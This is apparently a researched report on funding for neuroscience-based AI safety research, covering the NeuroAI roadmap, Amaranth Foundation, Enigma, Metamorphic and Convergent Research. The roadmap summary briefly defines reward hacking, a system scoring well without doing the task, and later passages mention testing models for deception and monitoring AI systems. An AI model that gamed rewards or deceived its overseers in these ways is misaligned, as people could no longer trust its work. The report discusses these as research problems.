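# Who funds neuroscience-based AI safety research

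## What is neuroscience-based AI safety research, and who could pay for it?

Neuroscience-based AI safety research uses knowledge of brains, or data from them, to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer. It is a small part of NeuroAI, the field in which neuroscience and AI research inform each other. Much of NeuroAI has aimed instead to make machines more capable.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap of about 100 pages, contains much of the case for neuroscience-based AI safety research. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote it for neuroscientists and AI safety funders. They collected ideas that had circulated in white papers, blog posts and short talks, and judged each by its feasibility and likely effect on safety. The Amaranth Foundation, a private funder of neuroscience and longevity research, released the roadmap in November 2024, and the authors revised it in April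 2025.

### The brain as a model

The paper argues that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they have traits engineers would like an AI system to have. They cope with situations unlike any they have met, usually explore without coming to harm, work out what a speaker means from an ambiguous sentence, and cooperate. If these traits come from the brain's architecture and the way it learns, then someone who understood both could try to build the traits into a machine.

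Mineault and colleagues accept that people also wage wars, hold prejudices and favor their own. A faithful copy of a brain would carry over its vices, and even a copy of an admirable person might turn out differently in new circumstances. So they propose copying only some abilities, such as robust perception or reasoning about other minds. This works only if the good parts can be separated from the bad ones. Robust eyesight probably can be. Cooperation looks harder, since the instincts that bind people to a group may also set them against outsiders. Mineault and colleagues think selection is easiest when researchers copy what the brain computes or how it computes it. They call selection speculative for a simulation of every cell.

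To say what "safer" means, they use a framework that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. It divides technical safety into three problems:

- Specification is the problem of getting a system to do what people meant. A system that finds a way to score well without doing the task (researchers call this reward hacking) fails here.
- Robustness is the problem of staying safe when inputs are unexpected or hostile. The standard failure is the adversarial example, an input with a small change that fools the machine. In the roadmap's illustration, an alteration that no person would notice leads an image-recognition network to label a chihuahua a microwave.
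- Assurance is the problem of checking that a system works as intended, either by watching its behavior or by looking inside it, which is the business of interpretability research.

### Seven proposals, then eight

The first edition of the roadmap weighed seven proposals. The revision added a chapter by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador on an "evolutionary curriculum", which makes eight. Summaries from 2024 give the lower number and Amaranth gives the higher one. In the order of the revised text, the proposals are these:

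- Reverse-engineer the senses. Researchers record neurons while an animal looks at images, and use the recordings to train a digital twin of that brain area, a computer model that predicts how the real neurons respond to new inputs. They then study the twin to learn why animal vision is so hard to fool.
- Build embodied digital twins. These would model a whole animal, including its brain activity, body and behavior, inside a simulated world. The hope is that brain data and a body together push the system toward behavior that people can live with.
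- Build biophysically detailed models. Here the simulation starts from the bottom, neuron by neuron, on the basis of a connectome: a map of the neurons in a brain, or part of one, and the connections between them.
- Develop better cognitive architectures. Scientists would write formal models of how people represent a task and reason about it, and fit them to large collections of human behavior. Because such models have separate modules, engineers could inspect each one.
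- Fine-tune AI on brain data. Engineers would adjust an existing AI model until its internal activity resembles recordings from people at the same task, so that it picks up how people reach a judgment as well as the judgment itself.
- Train AI through an evolutionary curriculum. Artificial agents would learn in roughly the order in which evolution produced abilities, from movement through social cooperation to tool use, and would hand a compressed version of what they learned to the next generation. Zador expects such agents to make mistakes that people recognize, and compares the process to the domestication of dogs.
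- Infer the brain's loss functions, meaning the goals that its learning serves. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a related plan for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns and decides by principles taken from the brain. He would find the innate drives behind human social and moral feeling, edit them, and install them in the machine.
- Use neuroscience methods for interpretability. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand a tangle of units that nobody designed to be readable, and some of their methods carry over to artificial networks.

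Each of these implies a theory of impact, the steps by which a funder expects its money to produce the result it wants. For the senses, the theory is roughly that a funder pays for recordings, which are used to train a twin. Scientists then find in the twin whatever makes animal vision robust, engineers build that into AI, and companies adopt it because it works better than what they already have.

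Mineault and colleagues tested the later steps from brain data to robust AI in a toy simulation. In place of the brain, they used a small "teacher" network that they had already hardened against adversarial examples. In the setting with the least training data, a student network that learned only the teacher's answers got 45 percent of attacked inputs right, while a student that also had to match the teacher's internal activity got 62 percent. But plain adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on the attacks, got 68 percent, and adding matching to it gained at most one point. In a second simulation, the benefit of matching shrank and then vanished as they added noise to the teacher's activity, and real neural recordings are noisy. They describe the direct path from brain data to robust AI as "rather narrow", and are more hopeful about new algorithms that a better understanding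 of the brain might inspire.

Much of the paper's experimental evidence is about recognizing pictures, although its stated concern is mainly future AI agents that act on their own. On moral judgment, which is closer to that concern, the paper cites one attempt to fine-tune language models on brain scans. That attempt found no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

### What it would cost

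Four of the proposals need new recordings of brain activity: the sensory twins, the embodied twins, the fine-tuning and the search for loss functions. For the sensory twins the authors estimated how much recording is enough. They pooled ten studies of visual areas and fitted a curve of the form

share explained = σ(a · log t + c)

where t is the recording time, a and c are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. The "share explained" is the part of a neuron's predictable response that the model gets right. Because time enters as a logarithm, each further gain costs a multiple of the hours already spent. To reach 80 percent, the curve gives about 3 hours for the first visual area of a macaque monkey, 8 hours for the same area in a mouse, and 26 hours for a later area in the macaque called V4. One session with current electrodes lasts three or four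 hours, so the first figure is within reach and V4 would take recordings over several days. All this is a best case, because the studies mostly tested their models on the same sort of images they had trained them on.

Human data is harder to get. The authors suggest at least tens of hours of recording per person for fine-tuning, ideally hundreds, and brain scanners need dedicated rooms and technicians. Watching what people do is also a much cheaper way to collect data. The authors cite an estimate that behavior conveys at most about 10 bits of information per second. Electrodes inside the brain can match that rate, and functional MRI, the common scanning method, comes within a factor of two.

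The detailed models need a connectome first. A simple extrapolation by volume puts the cost of mapping a brain with electron microscopes, the established method, at $1.5 trillion to $4.3 trillion for a macaque and $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human. Most of the expense is proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing each neuron. Proofreading the fruit fly connectome took 33 person-years. A mouse connectome would take between 300,000 and a million, and proofreading would account for more than 97 percent of the budget.

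Mineault and colleagues think molecular barcodes could lower the cost. Barcodes give each neuron its own combination of labels, so researchers can use a light microscope to match each fragment to its cell. If this removes the need for proofreading, a mouse connectome might cost $7 million, after a $10 million investment in equipment. With further improvements, the price could fall below $1 million per cubic centimeter, and they think a human map might then be possible in under ten years for under $1 billion. A human brain is about 1,300 cubic centimeters, so a $1 billion map would require the price to fall somewhat further. These are projections for a method that had not yet eliminated proofreading, and Mineault's coauthors include people with a stake in it: Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, which works on brain mapping, and Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research, the nonprofit behind E11 Bio. Even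 a finished map would leave gaps, because most connectomes show which neurons connect but little about how strongly, and in some circuits the strength appears to matter more.

The other three proposals need no new brain maps. Interpretability is probably the cheapest, since it uses methods that already exist. The evolutionary curriculum needs simulated worlds and computing time. Cognitive architectures need a new programming language, a lot of computing, and large experiments on human behavior, preferably on tasks where people far outperform machines.

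The paper recommends five coordinated projects for the next seven years: better devices for recording neurons, large recordings of natural behavior, virtual animals, a simplified simulation of the whole mouse cortex, and general-purpose models of neural activity. The list doesn't include costs.

### Why the usual funders might pass

Even if neuroscience-based AI safety research is worth doing, it doesn't fit neatly into the remit of any one institution that pays for research, since each has its own reasons for spending.

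An AI company makes its money from models, so it will probably pay for safety methods that work on the models it already has. If its image recognizer is easy to fool, the toy experiment above suggests that adversarial training is a better investment than a neuroscience-based method. A connectome is an even worse investment, because it takes years and, once published, helps competitors just as much. Interpretability is the exception, because AI researchers already do it. Mineault and colleagues concede that those researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights, but think that many more ideas remain unused.

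Health research agencies pay for electrodes, microscopes and brain maps to understand and treat disease, and that purpose affects what scientists measure. The roadmap calls for recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial images, which a clinic seems unlikely to request. It also criticizes many of the standard datasets for comparing AI models with brains as more than a decade old and collected for other purposes.

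University grants tend to suit a small team with a question it can answer in a few years. Some of the agenda fits that well, and the authors would leave work on robustness, interpretability tools and benchmarks to ordinary academic research. The large tools and datasets need engineers and years of work that may not produce a paper. For these, the authors suggest a national laboratory, a research nonprofit, an ambitious startup or a focused research organization (FRO). An FRO is a nonprofit team with a fixed term and set technical goals, built to produce a tool or dataset that others can use.

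That leaves the grantmakers who specialize in AI safety. They share the goal, and the authors wrote partly for them. But a grantmaker with a fixed budget has to weigh mapping a mouse brain against, for instance, testing current AI models for deception, which might produce results within months. Those who expect very powerful AI soon will tend to fund the testing. People in the two fields also know little of each other; the authors found the relevant research scattered among groups that rarely interact.

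This suggests that the money will come from unusual donors and public programs, or from people who have other goals and produce useful results while pursuing them. It doesn't prove that the work goes unfunded.

### Counting the money

Direct funding is money given with AI safety as a stated purpose. Enabling funding supports work done for another purpose, such as improving health or building brain-mapping tools, whose results AI safety researchers could use. Money for the same microscope could be either kind, depending on the funder's purpose. Enabling funding may well do more for AI safety in the end, but it is poor evidence that the funder believes in the safety argument, and a funder who never had safety in mind has no reason to steer the work toward it.

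It also matters whether an amount is a commitment (money promised, often over many years) or spending (money already paid out). Announcements usually give the commitment because it is larger.

Adding up funding announcements can count the same gift more than once. For example, a hypothetical donor promises $10 million over five years to an incubator, a nonprofit that sets up research projects, and announces the gift. The incubator reports $10 million in new support and assigns it all to a brain-mapping project, which reports that it has raised $10 million. The three announcements add up to $30 million, but they all describe the same $10 million, so it should be counted once, at the donor. After a year, the donor has paid the incubator $2 million, and the project has spent $1.5 million of that. The $10 million commitment and the $1.5 million in spending belong in separate columns.

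If the donor gave for "brain health and safe AI", the gift is direct funding under the definition above, but outsiders can't tell how much of it was for safety. In that case, $10 million is the most that could have been for safety.

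## What does the Amaranth Foundation fund?

The Amaranth Foundation mainly funds research on aging and the brain. Unlike most funders, it gives AI safety as a reason for some of its brain research, and it released the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues. All of its money comes from James Fickel, who made it in cryptocurrency.

### Fickel, his staff and Starbloom

The journalist Ashlee Vance profiled Fickel for Bloomberg in *Eight years ago, this crypto billionaire went all in on Ethereum* (2024). In 2016, at 25, Fickel put $400,000, everything he had earned from software work and stock trading, into the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A coin cost about 80 cents then and more than $3,000 by the time of the profile. During the pandemic he tired of the crypto business, moved from San Francisco to Austin and read about the science of aging. Then he began writing to startup founders to ask where to put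 his money.

Fickel founded Amaranth in July 2021 and the investment firm Starbloom Capital that September, according to *James Fickel*, a page on the longevity website Live Forever Club. Amaranth calls Starbloom its sister organization. Starbloom buys stakes in young companies working on longevity, neuroAI and other new technology, so Fickel can make money if they succeed. The two organizations also share staff. Amaranth lists Kevin Liang on its website as chief operating officer of both, and its longevity lead, Jarod Rutledge, manages a portfolio of health companies at Starbloom.

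Two other people at Amaranth matter more for AI safety. Joanne Peng, the research director, led its support for the Enigma Project (a Stanford effort to model the brain), E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech, which makes ultrasound brain implants. Patrick Mineault, the roadmap's lead author, is Amaranth's NeuroAI lead. His job is to make AI safer through neuroscience, according to *Patrick Mineault*, his biography in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. His salary therefore funds this work directly, even if it is a small part of what Amaranth spends.

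### What the totals cover

Four totals for Fickel's giving and investing are in circulation, and they overlap.

| Where the total comes from | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vance | $100 million | The first 18 months: 70 percent for startups, the rest for ambitious academic projects |
| Vance | Over $200 million | Startups and university labs, up to November 2024 |
| Amaranth Foundation website | Over $50 million | Research money "donated and committed"; undated |
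| Amaranth's post "The Foundations of Tomorrow" | Nearly $100 million in grants and over $250 million in early-stage investments | Amaranth and Starbloom together |

The website's figure of "over $50 million" is probably from about 2024. According to Vance, academic projects received about $30 million in the first 18 months, and the Enigma Project later received another $30 million. The $60 million total fits the website's figure but is well below the nearly $100 million in the post. The post is presumably more recent than the website's figure, since its grants and investments add up to about $350 million, far more than the $200 million Vance reported in late 2024.

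It is harder to tell how much of this Fickel has paid, because the website combines donations with commitments. Vance wrote that Fickel had invested the $200 million, while Live Forever Club's *Crypto millionaire funds cutting-edge brain research and longevity science* (2024), a summary of the same profile, describes it as a commitment.

Most of the named recipients work on aging or disease. Fickel's early investments included a company that develops drugs to help dogs live longer, another that hopes to reverse plaque buildup in arteries, and a third that makes cells to destroy tumors. He also invested in Bexorg, which keeps pig and human brains partly working after death so drug companies can test compounds on them.

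Granted AI, a search service for grant applicants, reproduces the project news from Amaranth's website. Of about sixteen items, only the announcement of the roadmap mentions AI safety. Amaranth has also supported fast grants of up to $500,000 for aging biologists, a prize for papers already published on aging, a fellowship for young scientists, and a tool for estimating what longer lives would do for the American economy. It has helped pay for laboratory methods at MIT and the Scripps research institute. The number of news items doesn't measure spending, but it suggests where the foundation has focused its attention.

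None of the totals includes a separate figure for neuroscience or AI safety. A tax return might help, because US private foundations have to list their grants each year, but no return for Fickel's foundation has turned up. A search for one may lead to Granted AI's *Amaranth Foundation*, which profiles a different charity with the same name, a small Philadelphia trust that got its tax ruling in 1994 and has a median grant of $500.

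The best available substitute is the Enigma grant, Amaranth's largest known grant. Fickel told Vance that he was interested in Enigma partly because of AI safety. If the whole $30 million counts as safety funding, it is a little under a third of Amaranth's grants and less than a tenth of the combined total for Amaranth and Starbloom. Probably only part of the grant should count, since Fickel had other reasons for making it, but any safety-related part of the money for E11 Bio would add to the total.

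### How brain research is supposed to make AI safer

Like the roadmap, Amaranth's theory of impact starts from the human brain as the only known general intelligence. Amaranth also considers the brain a relatively safe one. Neuroscientists could study prosocial behavior (behavior that benefits others) and work out what in the brain produces it. Engineers could then give AI a similar basis for cooperation. They might also draw on the brain's architecture to build AI that is easier to interpret than current systems.

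Fickel told Vance that a digital representation of the brain could help train AI systems and show how people think and how deeply their values are rooted. He wants AI to have values and ways of representing the world that resemble ours. He would also limit AI to roughly human abilities until researchers know how to design something more powerful safely.

I think much of the safety in this plan would come from the limit on abilities. People are relatively safe partly because each of them is weak. They get tired, they need other people, and neighbors can usually stop a person who turns violent. An AI with human values that could run thousands of copies of itself would have few of these restraints. Engineers might learn from neuroscience what to copy, but neuroscience can't make a company keep its models at a human level. None of the projects that Amaranth features addresses the limit on abilities.

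Amaranth doesn't seem to be funding the step about prosocial behavior, which is a separate problem. None of the featured projects studies how brains produce cooperation or concern for others. Enigma, the most expensive one, is mainly about vision. One could reasonably answer that the methods work best on vision, and that scientists should learn to model a simple system before a social one. But that leaves the part of the argument about values several steps beyond anything the grant funds.

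The claim about interpretability also needs defending, because brains are hard to interpret. Sanborn, a leader of Enigma, has written that early visual neurons have had a neat mathematical description for decades, while neurons in higher visual areas remain notoriously hard to characterize. An AI modeled on the brain could be just as hard to interpret. If scientists first understood the brain's design, they would at least know what the parts of such an AI were for, and could look for the same parts in the machine. Without that understanding, even a model that predicts neural activity well could be another network that nobody can interpret.

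Amaranth also needs its research to help safety more than it helps AI companies build stronger systems. Mineault touched on this in a November 2024 talk at an Ethereum conference in Bangkok, where he connected neuroAI to "d/acc", Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's idea that people should speed up technologies that favor defense over attack. Whether a model of the brain favors defense depends largely on who uses it. The same insight into how brains learn from little data could make an AI system more predictable or just more capable.

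Amaranth says the steps along the way would also let scientists run experiments on virtual brains and would help new neurotechnology reach patients sooner. These benefits would remain even if no AI company ever used the results. They make the grants a sensible bet for a donor who cares about brain health, so it is hard to tell from the grants how strongly he believes the safety argument.

### The 2025 request for information

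Amaranth says that large-scale data collection could drastically speed up the path to safer AI in less than seven years, which means by late 2031 if counted from the roadmap's release in November 2024. In 2025, however, the foundation issued a request for information that asked researchers for ideas, and framed it around the AI it expected by late 2027.

The right projects depend on which of the two dates is used. If the work has to matter by late 2027, researchers have little time to build new recording devices or map a mouse brain, so they would have to use existing data or use neuroscience methods to interpret current AI models. If the work can take until 2031, a long recording program has a better chance of being useful, though its results might still come after the systems they were meant to influence. A funder could reasonably split its money between the two kinds of project, since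 nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive.

A request for information collects ideas and doesn't oblige the funder to pay for any of them. Amaranth's project news lists no grants from this one, so there is no public sign yet that the nearer date has changed what the foundation funds.

### The Enigma Project

Sanborn announced Enigma on August 6, 2024, with an invitation to engineers, machine learning researchers and interpretability researchers. She leads the project with Barun Dutta and the neuroscientists Andreas Tolias and Tirin Moore. Stanford hosts the project, which partners with IMEC, a Belgian microelectronics institute that makes fine probes for recording from many neurons at once.

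The team is building a foundation model, which is a large model trained on a lot of varied data that others can adapt to many tasks. The data are recordings of neurons, together with what the animal was seeing and how it was behaving at the time. In an interview for Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, researchers in Tolias's lab mention recordings from more than 300 mice and over 200 billion data points of neural activity. They also wanted to extend the model to primates.

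Amaranth's $30 million is the only large gift to Enigma whose amount is public, but its schedule and conditions are not public. Stanford also gave Enigma time on Marlowe, the university's computing cluster, where the team went from 8 graphics processors to 64 and later trained on 128. Much of the data came from MICrONS, an earlier project to record and map part of the mouse visual system, so Amaranth paid for an ambitious team to extend existing work. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the resulting models, and its 21 authors include scientists in Göttingen and at Baylor College of Medicine and Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

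Fickel is interested in AI safety, but two descriptions of the team's work don't list it as a purpose or application. In the Marlowe interview, the lab said the work was meant to provide a tool for neuroscience and biology-based designs for more efficient computer vision. Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, a page on the same cluster's website, adds possible applications including research on neurological disorders, brain-computer interfaces and AI that learns more like a brain.

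Tolias's biographies mention two recognized safety goals, robustness and interpretability. According to Stanford's *Andreas Tolias*, he wants to reverse-engineer the principles of intelligence to create AI that is "smarter, more robust, trustworthy, and efficient". Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias*, his profile at a research charity that also supports his work, includes AI that is "inherently interpretable" among his aims. He and Fickel therefore share some goals, but Tolias also wants AI to be smarter, and he treats making it smarter and making it safer as parts of one project.

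The computing pages are limited evidence of whether the team cares about safety, because Stanford wrote them for people interested in computing. A scientist who cares about safety might not mention it in an interview about graphics processors. Better evidence of a safety program would be a promise from the team to deliver a specific result, such as an AI system that is more resistant to attack because of something they found in the recordings. Amaranth hasn't published any such condition for the grant.

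### Metamorphic

Metamorphic is a company in Palo Alto that grew out of Enigma. Sanborn lists herself as a founder. The company says members of its founding team worked on Enigma, MICrONS and IMEC's Neuropixels probes. Amaranth presents Metamorphic as working toward safer AI.

In Metamorphic's *Research Scientist [Computer Vision]*, a job advertisement, the company describes itself differently. It says it is combining machine learning with large-scale neuroscience to develop new approaches to intelligence, and it plans to train foundation models on neural data. It explains its name as a move "from artificial to natural intelligence", and it hopes to draw on the principles that make the brain efficient, flexible and robust. Of these three qualities, only robustness is a safety goal in the usual sense, and a company that sells robots or software also has commercial reasons to want it.

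Metamorphic's plans are clearer in another advertisement, *Robotics Engineer*. The company wants to put what it calls "neuro-aligned" models into physical machines, first a single tabletop robot arm and later two-armed and humanoid robots. "Neuro-aligned" here appears to mean that a model's activity resembles a brain's. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system pursues the goals people want it to, and a robot could have brain-like activity without doing that. The advertisement mentions "safety" only in connection with handling equipment.

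Metamorphic's *General Application* also listed openings in reinforcement learning, data pipelines, performance and model training. None of the jobs is a safety role. The closest Metamorphic comes to mentioning safety is asking for applicants who have ambitious goals for AI progress and want the best long-term outcomes, but nearly every AI company would say the same.

This alone doesn't show that Amaranth is wrong about Metamorphic. Job advertisements exist to attract engineers, and a founder may have a safety argument that she leaves out of them. If brain-like models turn out to be more robust by nature, the company's commercial success would spread a safer kind of AI, with little need for a safety department. That argument is coherent, but it depends on an unsettled scientific claim, and if the claim is false, a company that makes AI more capable could do harm. A charity can attach conditions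 to a grant, whereas a young company has to answer to its investors, who will mostly want it to grow.

Metamorphic's investors and the amount it has raised don't appear to be public. Any money Starbloom has put into it belongs with Starbloom's investments. Amaranth's $30 million for Enigma shouldn't be counted again as money for Metamorphic. Based on the company's stated aims, I would class support for it as enabling funding at best.

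### Depending on one fortune

The research program needs steady funding for years, which depends on Fickel's willingness and ability to keep paying. His fortune came from one very volatile asset. At 80 cents a coin, his $400,000 would have bought about 500,000 coins, which would have been worth about $1.5 billion at the time of Vance's profile if he had kept them all. He has presumably sold some, and accounts of the profile differ on whether he is a billionaire or a millionaire.

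The early record is fairly reassuring on this point. Ethereum's coin lost more than three quarters of its value between November 2021 and June 2022, within the 18 months in which Fickel's organizations put out their first $100 million. Even at the bottom, each coin was worth roughly a thousand times what he had paid for it, so he was still rich after the crash. His funding has continued since then. *Starbloom Capital*, a page in the investment database Pipeseed, lists the firm in three funding rounds in October and November 2025, for a maker of wearable sensors, an Ethereum privacy service and Bexorg.

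I worry more that Fickel will lose interest. He went from crypto to longevity within a few years, and then to brain science. A foundation with one donor can move as fast as he does, which is how a field this odd got money in the first place. Vance describes him as comfortable with risks that put other investors off. He led the first funding round for a blood-testing company that others avoided because it reminded them of Theranos, the diagnostics firm that collapsed in a fraud scandal. As the only donor, he can also leave whenever something else looks more exciting.

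The science would probably survive if Amaranth withdrew. Other donors, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, contributed to Forest Neurotech. Tolias is also an investigator in a ten-year collaboration on how brains respond to opportunities to act. The Simons Foundation supports it with $8 million a year, shared among its laboratories, according to Stanford Medicine's *Unraveling mysteries of human behavior*. But these backers are paying for medicine or basic science, so the mouse recordings might continue under another grant without anyone asking how they contribute to AI safety.

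### Advisers, authors and grantees

Amaranth's advisers, roadmap writers and grantees are often the same people. Its website lists six advisers, and at least four lead organizations that Amaranth or Fickel supports. Adam Marblestone runs Convergent Research, the parent of E11 Bio. Martin Borch Jensen is president of the nonprofit behind the fast grants for aging research. Alex Colville, Amaranth's former chief of staff, and Laura Deming started age1, a longevity fund whose largest backer is Fickel. Five of the six advisers work in longevity, and the sixth, Marblestone, once worked at Google DeepMind. None of their biographies describes a career in AI safety.

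The roadmap was similarly co-written by several people who would be obvious candidates for the money it proposes spending on recording neurons. Its authors include Marblestone, Andrew Payne of E11, and Tolias and Sanborn of Enigma, as well as Peng, who led the grants to E11 and Enigma.

Mineault and colleagues began their summary on the forum LessWrong by disclosing that Amaranth had released the roadmap. They also published results that weakened their case, including the toy experiment in which ordinary adversarial training beat their method. The field is so small that almost anyone who knows what a connectome costs has some stake in making one, and a roadmap written without those people would probably have less reliable numbers.

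The order of events also helps them a little, because Enigma's leaders can't have used the finished roadmap to win Amaranth's grant. Enigma had launched by August 2024 and had the money by the time Vance's profile appeared, two weeks before the roadmap came out. But the roadmap can't have been an independent reason for the grant either. Amaranth had already chosen some of its main projects, and it then published a long argument for more work of that kind, with the leaders of those projects among its authors.

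That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it affects which question Mineault and colleagues asked. They mostly compare neuroscience-based approaches to AI safety with one another. A separate question is whether $30 million would do more for safety at Enigma or in a group that tests current AI models, and someone who funds neither kind of work would be better placed to answer it.

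## How does Convergent Research build focused research organizations?

Two of the projects Fickel supports, E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech, are focused research organizations (FROs). Both began at Convergent Research, a US nonprofit that looks for technical problems holding back a field of science, starts an FRO to solve each one, and stays on to help run it.

### A gap that brain mappers noticed

The idea for focused research organizations came out of neuroscience. According to Winn's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*, most of the people who first discussed it were trying to map the brain in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT. Marblestone talked it over with Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne, who now runs E11. He told MIT that their attempts to start large brain-mapping projects had convinced them that there was too little funding for medium-sized teams that wanted to build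 scientific infrastructure as nonprofits.

In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked the next US administration to fill the gap, which they blamed on the incentives at existing institutions. Universities reward people for individual work, which makes it hard to keep a team of engineers working on one shared system. Companies are good at teamwork but have little reason to build a tool and give it away. Agencies such as the National Institutes of Health and the military research agency DARPA mostly pay outside laboratories and firms, which keep their own incentives even when one program manager coordinates them. An FRO would employ the whole team full-time under a chief executive and would answer to its funders.

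Convergent's model of success is DNA sequencing. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) points out that the cost of sequencing a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny over two decades, and that scientists found many uses for sequencing that its inventors hadn't foreseen. Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, who co-founded Convergent, want each FRO to do something similar for a smaller problem. E11, for example, is trying to make brain wiring maps a hundred times cheaper.

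Marblestone tests proposals by asking whether an existing institution could do the work with more money. If it could, the work probably isn't a job for an FRO, he said in an interview for the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* (2025). Enigma is an awkward case for this test. Amaranth's $30 million would have paid for a whole FRO, but it went to a team at Stanford, which shows that a university can host this kind of work, at least when a donor is generous and the professors want it. The argument for an FRO is stronger at E11, which is developing a cheaper method that will most benefit scientists in other laboratories.

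### What an FRO costs and how it ends

Published figures for the cost of an FRO range from $20 million to $100 million. Sources include the 2020 proposal, the 2025 article and *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a 2022 comment in Nature by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026) gives the highest minimum cost. It is an issue of an industry newsletter produced with a project of Protocol Labs, a Convergent donor.

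| Source | Cost of one FRO | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020 | $25–75 million | 5–7 years |
| Marblestone and colleagues, 2022 | $20–100 million | About 5 years |
| Marblestone and Gamick, 2025 | $20–50 million | 3–7 years |
| Neurotech Futures, 2026 | $50–100 million | 5–7 years |

The 2025 range probably best reflects what Convergent has done. Convergent has raised almost $400 million for ten to twelve FROs, or at most $40 million each, even if it kept nothing for its own staff. That pays for 10 to 30 full-time employees. In 2020, Rodriques and Marblestone estimated that an FRO would spend $5 million to $15 million a year, roughly ten times what a typical academic grant provides but comparable to a DARPA project.

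Convergent first copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical milestones into a contract years ahead. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams couldn't forecast their work that well. Convergent now gives a team one long-range aim and points at which it may abandon the project. The team revises its near-term goals several times a year. This is sensible for research, but donors have more trouble telling a change of plan from a missed target. Convergent sits on each FRO's board partly to make that judgment.

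Convergent tries to secure most of the budget at the start. Running out of money midway is a particular danger because a team moving that fast can't easily stop to raise more.

Under the 2020 proposal, FROs would close on schedule and be renewed only in exceptional cases. Each would publish or license its inventions, and a company, a larger public project or a permanent facility might carry on the work. Convergent now asks every team to plan early for one of three endings: a lasting foundation (".org"), a state-funded service (".gov") or a business (".com"). Rodriques has become more relaxed about the schedule. He told the Federation of American Scientists that three years or seven would be fine if the mission needed it. By December 2025, a few FROs had turned into new nonprofits, and Marblestone expected the first major commercial spinouts soon.

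The weak point of the FRO model for AI safety is that an FRO depends on other people to use its tool after it ends. Convergent gives each FRO an "impact committee" of experts to help find those users. For a brain map to make AI safer, some people who build or test AI have to use it, and they need a reason to do so.

### Convergent's donors and its brain projects

Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent in 2021. Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organization, presented it as the first initiative of a new network. Marblestone previously worked at the brain-interface company Kernel. He has led Convergent since it began, but he is due to become an adviser on December 1, 2026, according to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*.

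Convergent says on its *About us* page that the almost $400 million came from more than 30 individuals and institutions. It describes the money as "secured", which could include commitments that donors have yet to pay. The total also overlaps with Fickel's giving, since he and Amaranth are both on the donor list.

Eric and Wendy Schmidt are the most frequent donors in Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organization Portfolio*, a 2025 list of its projects. They supported five of the seven full-sized FROs. The investor Ken Griffin paid for work on proteins and, through his organization Griffin Catalyst, for Forest. The wider donor list includes the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Wellcome, the Simons Foundation's international arm and two US government agencies. It also includes funders known for their interest in AI risk, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that list doesn't show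 what their gifts were for. Open Philanthropy's $1.1 million grant in 2025, for instance, came from its fund for economic and scientific growth.

Most of the money for Convergent's FROs has gone to those outside neuroscience, which have worked on microbes, proteins, drug side effects, immunology, mathematical proof and telescopes. Two of the US FROs, E11 and Forest, work on the brain. Fickel, the Schmidts and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation supported both, and the Hearst Foundations supported E11. In April 2026 Convergent added a British FRO, Meridial, which ARIA funds.

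Convergent doesn't publish how much each donor gave to each FRO, so Fickel's share of the money for E11 and Forest is unknown, as is the share given with AI safety in mind.

### Is AI safety one of Convergent's reasons?

Convergent gives AI safety as a reason for some of its plans, but not for its brain projects. In its portfolio, it says E11 is meant to speed up neuroscience and improve human health, and Forest is meant to "empower individuals and improve lives". Marblestone, who coauthored the roadmap, makes the safety argument for brain research there, but that doesn't show why the Schmidts or the Hearst Foundations gave money.

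In 2025, Marblestone and Gamick listed "controlling AI systems" among the urgent problems that future FROs might take on, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and coral reefs. A British training program that Convergent ran with ARIA had already drawn nearly 100 applications, in areas that included mathematics for safe AI. Five teams won places, including one working on hardware that could help govern AI. The two organizations that ARIA then funded were Meridial, which images connections between neurons, and Echo Labs, which models ecosystems.

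In 2026 Convergent advertised for a partner to build a set of projects in "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to benefit from AI while withstanding its risks. The job advertisement, *AI Partner*, begins with Convergent's concern that AI is advancing faster than the world can build defenses. Convergent suggests work on detecting new pathogens, proving that software is secure, monitoring AI systems and governing computing power, but doesn't list neuroscience. The new partner would have six months to write the plan, so the projects were still an ambition when Convergent advertised the job.

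The older project closest to Convergent's idea of AI safety seems to be Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Marblestone and Gamick think AI could use it to prove that software behaves as intended, which does not require a brain map.

Donors' interests may partly explain the new emphasis. Convergent wants the partner to build trust with funders who are "now committing serious capital to AI resilience". The OpenAI Foundation, which has a program of that name, is already on Convergent's donor list. A nonprofit that raises money project by project tends to start the projects that donors want, and donors who care about AI risk don't yet seem to be asking Convergent for neuroscience.

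### Forest Neurotech and Merge Labs

Forest is the clearest example so far of what a brain FRO can lead to. Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded it in 2023 to build an implant that images the brain with ultrasound. The electrodes in current implants reach a few millimeters into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound travels many centimeters and can resolve detail of about a tenth of a millimeter, as Norman explained in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. It can therefore image most of the brain, but not in enough detail to distinguish single neurons.

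The team had a device in human studies in under three years, a pace that Neurotech Futures calls unprecedented for a medical device. The team saved months by using an ultrasound chip that the company Butterfly Network had already developed. Much of the research was on mental health disorders.

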